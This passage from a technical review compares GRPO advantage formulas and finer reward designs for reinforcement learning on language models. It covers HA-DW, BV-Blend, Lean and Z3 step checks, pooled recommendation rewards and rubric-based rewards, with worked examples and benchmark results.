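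BV-Blend's baseline can be inaccurate for a given prompt, since prompts on the same subject can differ greatly in difficulty. Its advantages can also exceed GRPO's limit of sqrt(G − 1). If a cluster's past success rate is 1% and w is close to 1, a correct answer gets an advantage of about +10, compared with at most +2.65 under GRPO with a group of eight. A wrong answer that the checker marks correct would get the same advantage.

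Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems. On mathematics benchmarks, BV-Blend averaged 51.7%, compared with 45.5% for their own GRPO run. On benchmarks from other subjects, it averaged 64.1%, compared with 57.3%. These gains are much larger than expected from the noise measure alone. Differences in step size and the changed weighting of prompts may contribute. The main comparison includes neither RL-ZVP nor another method with a historical baseline.

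### Correcting mixed groups

Yang and colleagues propose correcting advantages only in mixed groups, where they are biased too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones. The bias arises because a mixed group of eight has at least one correct answer, so its average reward is at least 1/8 even if the model's true success rate is lower. The bias disappears when tied groups are also counted, but they argue that only mixed groups affect learning.

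Their method, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate C of the model's overall accuracy and multiplies each advantage by

λ × exp(D × |m − C|)

Here m is the share of correct answers in the group and λ is a constant. D is +1 for correct answers to prompts that are harder than usual (m below C) and for wrong answers to easier ones. Otherwise it is −1. With C = 0.5 and λ = 1, the advantage of a lone correct answer in a group of eight rises from +2.65 to +3.85, and that of each wrong answer moves from −0.38 to −0.26. Advantages in the all-wrong group stay at zero. In the nearly tied group, the untidy answer's penalty grows from −2.65 to −4.36, so HA-DW makes inflation worse.

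On mathematics benchmarks, HA-DW raised GRPO's average from 46.5% to 48.7% on Qwen3-4B-Base and from 49.6% to 52.5% on Qwen3-8B-Base. On the smaller model, the gain on MATH-500 came mainly from the hardest problems, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points. Fixing C at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 instead of tracking the model's history still gave averages of 47.8% to 48.1%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the tracking.

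These results support giving rare successes more weight, but they don't support the claim that ties bias GRPO's average update. Gan and colleagues doubled the advantages of correct answers on hard prompts, which also helped and doesn't rely on that claim. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives more weight to prompts whose groups contain few or no successes, and finds that this helps most when training from scratch.

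*Quantile Advantage Estimation*, by Wu, Huang and colleagues, gets a similar emphasis by replacing the group's mean reward with a quantile, which is the reward at a chosen position in the sorted list. The quantile is 0 on hard prompts, so only the rare successes get a nonzero advantage, and 1 on easy prompts, so only the remaining failures do. If all the rewards in a group are tied, every advantage is still zero because every reward equals the quantile.

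### The formulas side by side

The table shows each formula applied to the two groups. The figures use a batch standard deviation of 0.3 for batch scaling, six virtual rewards for AVSPO, and the settings from the examples above for BV-Blend and HA-DW. The GDPO figures are the values before its final batch scaling.

| Method | All-wrong group | Nearly tied group: untidy answer / others | Main cost |
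|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | −2.65 / +0.38 | Inflates small differences |
| Dr. GRPO | 0 | −0.009 / +0.001 | Reward scales and learning rate need tuning |
| Batch scaling | 0 | −0.03 / +0.004 | Advantages depend on the rest of the batch |
| GDPO, equal weights | 0 | −2.65 / +0.38 | Side scores can outweigh correctness |
| GDPO, formatting weight 0.01 | 0 | −0.03 / +0.004 | Each weight needs tuning |
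| Sign | −1 | +0.98 / +1 | Noisy on very hard and very easy prompts |
| AVSPO | −0.73 | −2.65 / +0.38 | More noise from tied groups |
| RL-ZVP | Negative, varies by token | −2.65 / +0.38 | Entropy is a poor guide to errors |
| BV-Blend | −0.35 | +1.38 / +1.42 | Needs clusters and a reward history; advantages can become very large |
| HA-DW | 0 | −4.36 / +0.23 | Increases inflation |

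## Making the reward finer

A reward with more levels can separate answers that a coarse reward scores the same, but the update helps only if the new differences reflect answer quality. This matters most when every answer in a group is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so if the scores differ, some of the wrong answers get positive advantages and become more likely.

### Checking logical steps with a solver

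Logic is a good place to try finer rewards because a program can check each step as well as the conclusion. Z3, a solver for logical formulas, can test whether a step follows from the premises by searching for a case where the premises are true and the step is false. *Logic-Verified GRPO* uses Z3 to check each step of a model's reasoning separately and gives credit in proportion to the steps' validity.

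The researchers tested the method with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on FOLIO and ProntoQA, two sets of logic questions written in English. Both the step-check reward and an ordinary final-answer reward raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. Their results differed on questions whose correct answer is "Unknown" because the premises don't settle it. The model got 41.7% of these right before training, 55.6% after training with step checks and 38.9% after training on final answers alone.

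Step checks may help here because a lucky "True" or "False" no longer earns full credit without valid reasoning. But the evidence is limited. The three percentages match 15, 20 and 14 correct answers out of 36, so the lead over final-answer training may be only six questions.

### Partial credit for failed counterexamples

In Zouak and colleagues' work on disproving false conjectures, a finer reward had the opposite effect. Their general formula was

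reward = α × (share of conditions met) + β × (conclusion refuted) + γ × (correct format) − δ × (gave up) − ε × (did not parse)

The conditions are the conjecture's remaining hypotheses, which a valid counterexample must satisfy. Every other bracket is 1 or 0. The dense version used α = 0.25, β = 0.65, γ = 0.10, δ = 0.30 and ε = 1. The sparse version set β and ε to 1 and the rest to 0. For correctly formatted answers that parse, the two versions give these rewards:

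| Answer | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refutes the conclusion and meets every condition | 1.00 | 1 |
| Refutes the conclusion but meets no condition | 0.75 | 1 |
| Meets every condition but doesn't refute the conclusion | 0.35 | 0 |
| Does neither | 0.10 | 0 |
| Gives up | −0.20 | 0 |

Over four training seeds, models trained with the dense reward found valid counterexamples for 49% of test conjectures and those trained with the sparse reward for 46%, a difference within the noise. Zouak and colleagues then gave the models 347 true theorems in the same prompt format. True theorems have no counterexamples, so the correct response was to recognize the theorem as true. The sparse-reward models did so 66% of the time and the dense-reward models 33%. The sparse reward did not simply teach models to give up on everything, since in the run the researchers examined in detail, the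 sparse-reward model gave up on only 10% of false conjectures, compared with 2% for the dense-reward model.

A small group shows how the finer reward could cause this. Suppose three of four answers meet every condition without refuting the conclusion, and the fourth gives up. The sparse reward gives all four 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the dense reward, the three failed counterexamples each get an advantage of +0.58, and the answer that gave up gets −1.73. Every training conjecture was false, so giving up was never the right response during training, and the dense reward taught the model to avoid it.

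Zouak and colleagues attribute the damage to the partial credit given for meeting conditions, but their dense reward also penalised giving up. Even without the partial credit, a wrong answer in the right format would earn 0.10 and giving up would earn −0.20. Runs that removed each term separately would show which one mattered. The damage also depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked directly whether a theorem was true or false, the sparse reward's average lead shrank from 33 points to 4, and one of the four seeds favoured the dense reward.

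### Scoring the steps of a Lean proof

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* takes step scores from the Lean proof checker, which reports which tactics contain errors when a proof fails. Every tactic in a valid proof scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The method subtracts the group's share of valid proofs from each score and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic, which is usually part of the tactic's name.

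If all the proofs in a group fail, the share of valid proofs is 0, so the added terms are −0.05 and −0.1. The group is no longer tied, but no wrong step gets a positive advantage. Sound steps are still discouraged, but less than faulty ones. If all the proofs are valid, every added term is 1 − 1 = 0 and the group remains tied.

Keeping the scores negative in failed proofs makes sense because Lean can accept a tactic as sound even if it brings the proof no closer to completion. A positive score for each sound tactic could teach the model to pad failed proofs with steps that don't advance them.

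In mixed groups, the new scores depend mostly on whether the whole proof is valid. Suppose half the proofs in a group are valid. The first token of each tactic gets 1 + 0.5 = +1.5 in a valid proof. In a failed proof, it gets −1.55 if the step is sound and −1.6 if it is not. A sound step in a failed proof therefore scores only 0.05 more than a faulty one, but 3.05 less than a step in a valid proof.

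The researchers trained STP-Lean, a seven-billion-parameter prover, on 10,000 examples and tested it on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems. One version used the same penalty for every tactic in a failed proof, so it could not distinguish sound steps from faulty ones:

| Training | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
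|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| GRPO on whole proofs | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Tactic scores, one penalty | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| Tactic scores, two penalties | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

With a single penalty, the model kept much of the improvement over GRPO on miniF2F but not on ProofNet. Some of the benefit on miniF2F therefore came from giving extra weight to the start of each tactic, not from grading the steps. The gains are also small. On a second prover, tactic scores with two penalties beat GRPO by 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points, and one point on miniF2F's 244-problem test set is about two and a half problems. However, the scores add almost no computation, because Lean has to check every proof anyway.

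### When side scores contradict the proof checker

Developers often want proofs that are short as well as valid, but a reward that combines these aims can punish valid proofs. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, tested a reward of +1 for a valid proof and −1 for an invalid one, plus two scores between −1 and +1 for brevity and lack of repetition. All three parts had equal weight.

A long, repetitive valid proof might receive a reward of 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a short invalid one receives −1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = +0.8. If a group contains one such valid proof and seven such invalid ones, the valid proof gets an advantage of −2.65.

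Yan and colleagues prove that correct answers can receive negative advantages, but they say this happens only if the correct answers' average reward is below the group's. That condition is too strict, because in the earlier length-penalty example the correct answers' average was twice the group's, yet the longest correct answer still got a negative advantage.

Their remedy lets the checker decide the sign of the advantage and the side scores its size. If S is an answer's combined side score, rescaled to run from 0 for the group's lowest to 1 for its highest, the advantages are

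valid proof: +S

invalid proof: −(1 − S)

The method uses this rule when the share of valid proofs is below a threshold. The rule prevents a valid proof from being discouraged, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learns from it. In the example above, the valid proof has the lowest side score and the seven failures share the highest, but all eight get 0, so the group's only success has no effect. The rescaling can also inflate trivial differences. If eight invalid proofs are alike except that one is slightly longer, that one gets −1 and the others get 0.

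The experiments started from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and averaged ten runs. The version trained on validity alone scored 84.8% on miniF2F and solved 27 of 644 problems from the Putnam university competition. The version trained on the combined reward scored 83.2% and solved 24. Adding the side scores seems to have reduced the number of valid proofs, although it shortened the average miniF2F output from about 9,600 tokens to 7,900. When the checker decided the advantage's sign, the model scored 85.3% on miniF2F, with outputs averaging about 9,000 tokens, and solved 31 Putnam problems. However, 30% of that version's training problems were especially hard, compared with 20% for the other two, so the advantage rule may not explain the improvement.

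### Rewarding steps in arithmetic

Mathematical solutions in ordinary language have no proof checker to verify each step, but a program can compare the steps with a reference solution. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used this method to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with groups of five. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise. They also tried three mixtures:

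| Weight of process reward | Weight of outcome reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The ten-point gap between the two pure rewards doesn't isolate the effect of finer scores, because the process reward also used the worked solutions, which contain much more information than the final answers. Each result comes from a single run, so the low score for the mixture with 10% process reward may be due to chance. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two rewards conflicted. Inflation alone is an unlikely explanation. Group scaling would enlarge the process scores in groups that tied on the final answer, but those groups would then get the same advantages as under the pure process reward, which did best.

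Higher accuracy didn't bring better reasoning. On 45 test questions, 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% of the outcome-only model's. The process-only solutions also differed from the reference length by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-only solutions. These measurements contradict the paper's abstract, which describes the process-only solutions as more valid and closer to the reference length.

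### The price of estimating each step's value

Without reference steps, a program can estimate how useful a step was by continuing from it many times. Singh and colleagues tested this Monte-Carlo reward on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the same matched budgets as in their work on prompt selection. They cut each solution at five points into six segments. The model wrote four continuations from each cut, and the share that reached the right answer was used to estimate the chance of success from that point. A segment earned credit if it raised this chance and lost credit if it lowered it. They added these credits to the ordinary GRPO advantages.

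After equal numbers of updates, the Monte-Carlo reward led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 percentage points. But its continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same token budget, the Monte-Carlo run made only 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO, and finished 14.3 points behind. At equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind. This gap was smaller because the software generates continuations in large batches and never trains on them.

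Using fewer continuations reduced the loss but didn't remove it:

| Continuations per cut | Difference from GRPO at equal tokens | Difference at equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.3 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

Singh and colleagues also replaced the continuations with a simple regression that predicted success from the model's internal activations. In one version, each segment's reward was the change in predicted success, and at equal tokens this finished 0.4 points behind GRPO, which was within the noise. Another version subtracted the predicted success from the final reward and finished 0.7 points ahead. But fitting the regression took time, and at equal training time the first version was 1.2 points behind GRPO and the second was 0.7 points behind.

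Nearly all of the 14.3-point loss came from generating continuations, which a Lean or Z3 check doesn't need. The loss is therefore not evidence against symbolic step checks, which these experiments did not include. The result at equal updates is more relevant because it leaves out the compute used to score steps. The gain there was 1.5 points, about the size of the best improvements from Lean's tactic scores. A symbolic check could do better if it found errors more reliably, or worse, because a step can be valid without being useful. For now, step checks that take little compute look worth trying, but there is little reason to expect large gains from them.

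### Pooling several people's answers

Li and colleagues greatly reduced ties without adding reward levels. In their film-recommendation experiments, an average of 5.3 people replied to each Reddit request. Rank-GRPO, the method they started from, turns each reply into a separate training example. The model writes eight ranked lists of 20 films, and each position in a list earns 1 if the person who wrote the reply named that film and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares the eight lists position by position.

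People rarely suggest the same films, so a good list can score zero if the program happens to pick a reply that suggests different ones. The choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55.0% of comparisons, all eight lists received the same score.

Li and colleagues' method, ReMaRk, pools the replies to each request, so a film earns a reward of 1 if anyone who replied named it. It also samples every request equally often instead of once per reply. Pooling lowered the share of comparisons without a signal to 12.4% for films, from 62.9% to 22.2% for books, and from 80.1% to 38.4% for music.

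Across ten combinations of model and dataset, ReMaRk matched Rank-GRPO's 2,000-step validation score in 25% to 53% of the steps. The score was the share of people's suggestions that appeared in the model's list. On test data after 2,000 steps, ReMaRk led by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. For a two-billion-parameter model, equal sampling alone added 0.2 points and the pooled reward another 1.4.

Other ways to reduce ties worked less well. Doubling the number of lists per request didn't help Rank-GRPO. Dynamic sampling helped slightly but made each step take three times as long, and ReMaRk still scored 1.3 points higher. These results make sense if the main problem was the reward itself, since with either method a good list can still score zero against one person's taste.

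ReMaRk's benefit was mostly speed. When Li and colleagues trained both methods until neither improved, ReMaRk never scored significantly lower than Rank-GRPO, though its final score was not always higher. In four of seven comparisons, it reached Rank-GRPO's best score with 18% to 63% of the computing time. The method offers little for datasets with only one reply per request, because there is nothing to pool.

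The principle may apply beyond recommendations. ProtoQA is a set of common-sense questions, each answered by about 100 people. After 250 training steps, the model trained with pooling found a share of these people's answers that was 3.7 points higher than the model trained without it. With longer training, the model without pooling caught up on the test set.

### Why Li and colleagues kept a reward of 0 or 1

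Pooling could also have produced a finer reward, the share of people who named each film. Li and colleagues prove that using this share gives the same expected update as picking one reply at random, with the same or less noise, if the advantages are divided by a fixed number. The proof doesn't hold under group scaling because the divisor changes with the rewards.

Suppose 40 people reply to a request. At one position, seven of the eight lists name films that nobody suggested, and the eighth names a film that one person suggested. The rewards are seven 0s and one 0.025. With the sample standard deviation, the eighth list gets an advantage of +2.47, the same as if all 40 people had suggested the film. With n replies, group scaling can amplify one person's vote n-fold.

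One run trained a Llama-3.2-3B model with the averaged reward and group scaling but no control on list length. It failed badly, with the model's KL divergence from its reference rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A Qwen3.5-2B model trained with the averaged reward and a length control had no trouble, and finished within 0.1 points of the pooled 0-or-1 reward over three seeds. The runs differed in both model and length control, so they don't show that amplified votes caused the failure. Li and colleagues describe the n-fold amplification as a worst case.

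They kept the 0-or-1 reward because group scaling can't amplify it in this way. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation would also have controlled the amplification, but it made their two-billion-parameter model slightly worse with either reward.

The simpler reward lost little information. Most of the films (88%) had each been named by only one person, so the average could rarely distinguish a popular suggestion from an unusual one. A bonus for films that at least two people had named didn't help either. Reducing the noise in the reward mattered more than giving it more levels.

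### Turning expert judgement into a rubric

Some tasks have no answer key and no group of people who have already replied. Bansal and colleagues built a finer reward for their search-query task from a small amount of expert work. Experts graded about 100 pairs of questions and rewrites from 0 to 2 according to whether the retrieved documents answered the question, and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into four criteria:

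| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning of the question | 0.35 |
| Keeps or clarifies names and other key details | 0.25 |
| Adds terms that make the search more specific | 0.25 |
| Is a clean, single-line query | 0.15 |

A language model scored each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion. Before training, Bansal and colleagues compared its scores with expert judgements that they had set aside. They then combined the rubric with a continuous score for how well the search had worked. The table compares the share of untied groups before training with the share of 9,000 test questions for which the answer appeared in the top three or top ten results:

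| Reward | Untied groups | Top three | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Hit or miss | 6.5% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Continuous search score | 41.4% | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Search score and rubric (85% and 15%) | 44.6% | 74.0% | 83.9% |

The continuous search score broke many ties, but searching with the trained model's rewrites did no better than searching with the original question. This may be because the reward also favoured rewrites that kept the question's words, which could have taught the model to change very little.

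Adding the rubric broke few further ties but improved the top-three result by about two points, so most of its benefit must have come from ranking answers better in groups that were already untied. Changing the rubric's weight to 30% or 45% made almost no difference. Two other language models not used in the training reward also gave slightly higher scores to answers based on the rubric-trained model's searches.

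### Testing a finer reward before training

A developer can test most properties of a proposed reward on saved groups of answers. The most important property is the order of the levels. Experts can rank a small sample, and the developer can count how often the reward reverses their order. For partial solutions, the developer can run Monte-Carlo continuations once on a few hundred examples, although they take too much compute for training. Partial solutions with higher scores should lead to correct answers more often.

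The developer should separately check the gaps between reward levels, because partial credit should leave every wrong answer below every correct one. In Yan and colleagues' reward, validity was worth 2 points, but the two side scores together could differ by almost 4, so an invalid proof could outscore a valid one. Doubling the weight of validity would have prevented this, although a long valid proof could still have fallen below the average in a mostly valid group. If the reward takes fractional values, the developer should also recompute the advantages with and without group scaling to see whether single votes or rounding differences dominate.

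A developer can check a finer reward by reading the answers that receive the largest positive advantages in groups with no correct answer. The reward is helping if those answers are closer to a solution, but a tie would be better if they merely parse, use fewer tokens or avoid giving up. This check would also catch a side score like the prediction bonus that made the household-task agents collapse. To keep some step information without encouraging any wrong answer, a developer can use only negative scores in failed attempts, as the Lean method does, and not subtract their average.

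Compute is checked last because the acceptable amount depends on how much the reward helps. Singh and colleagues estimated that one update with the Monte-Carlo reward was equivalent to 1.56 ordinary updates, so it would have been worthwhile only if it took less than 1.56 times as much compute. It used about eleven times as many tokens. The same method overestimated final accuracy by an average of 0.8 to 1.8 points for the rewards they checked. A reward that passes the other checks therefore still needs a pilot run against ordinary GRPO with the same total training time, including time spent waiting for the solver or judge.
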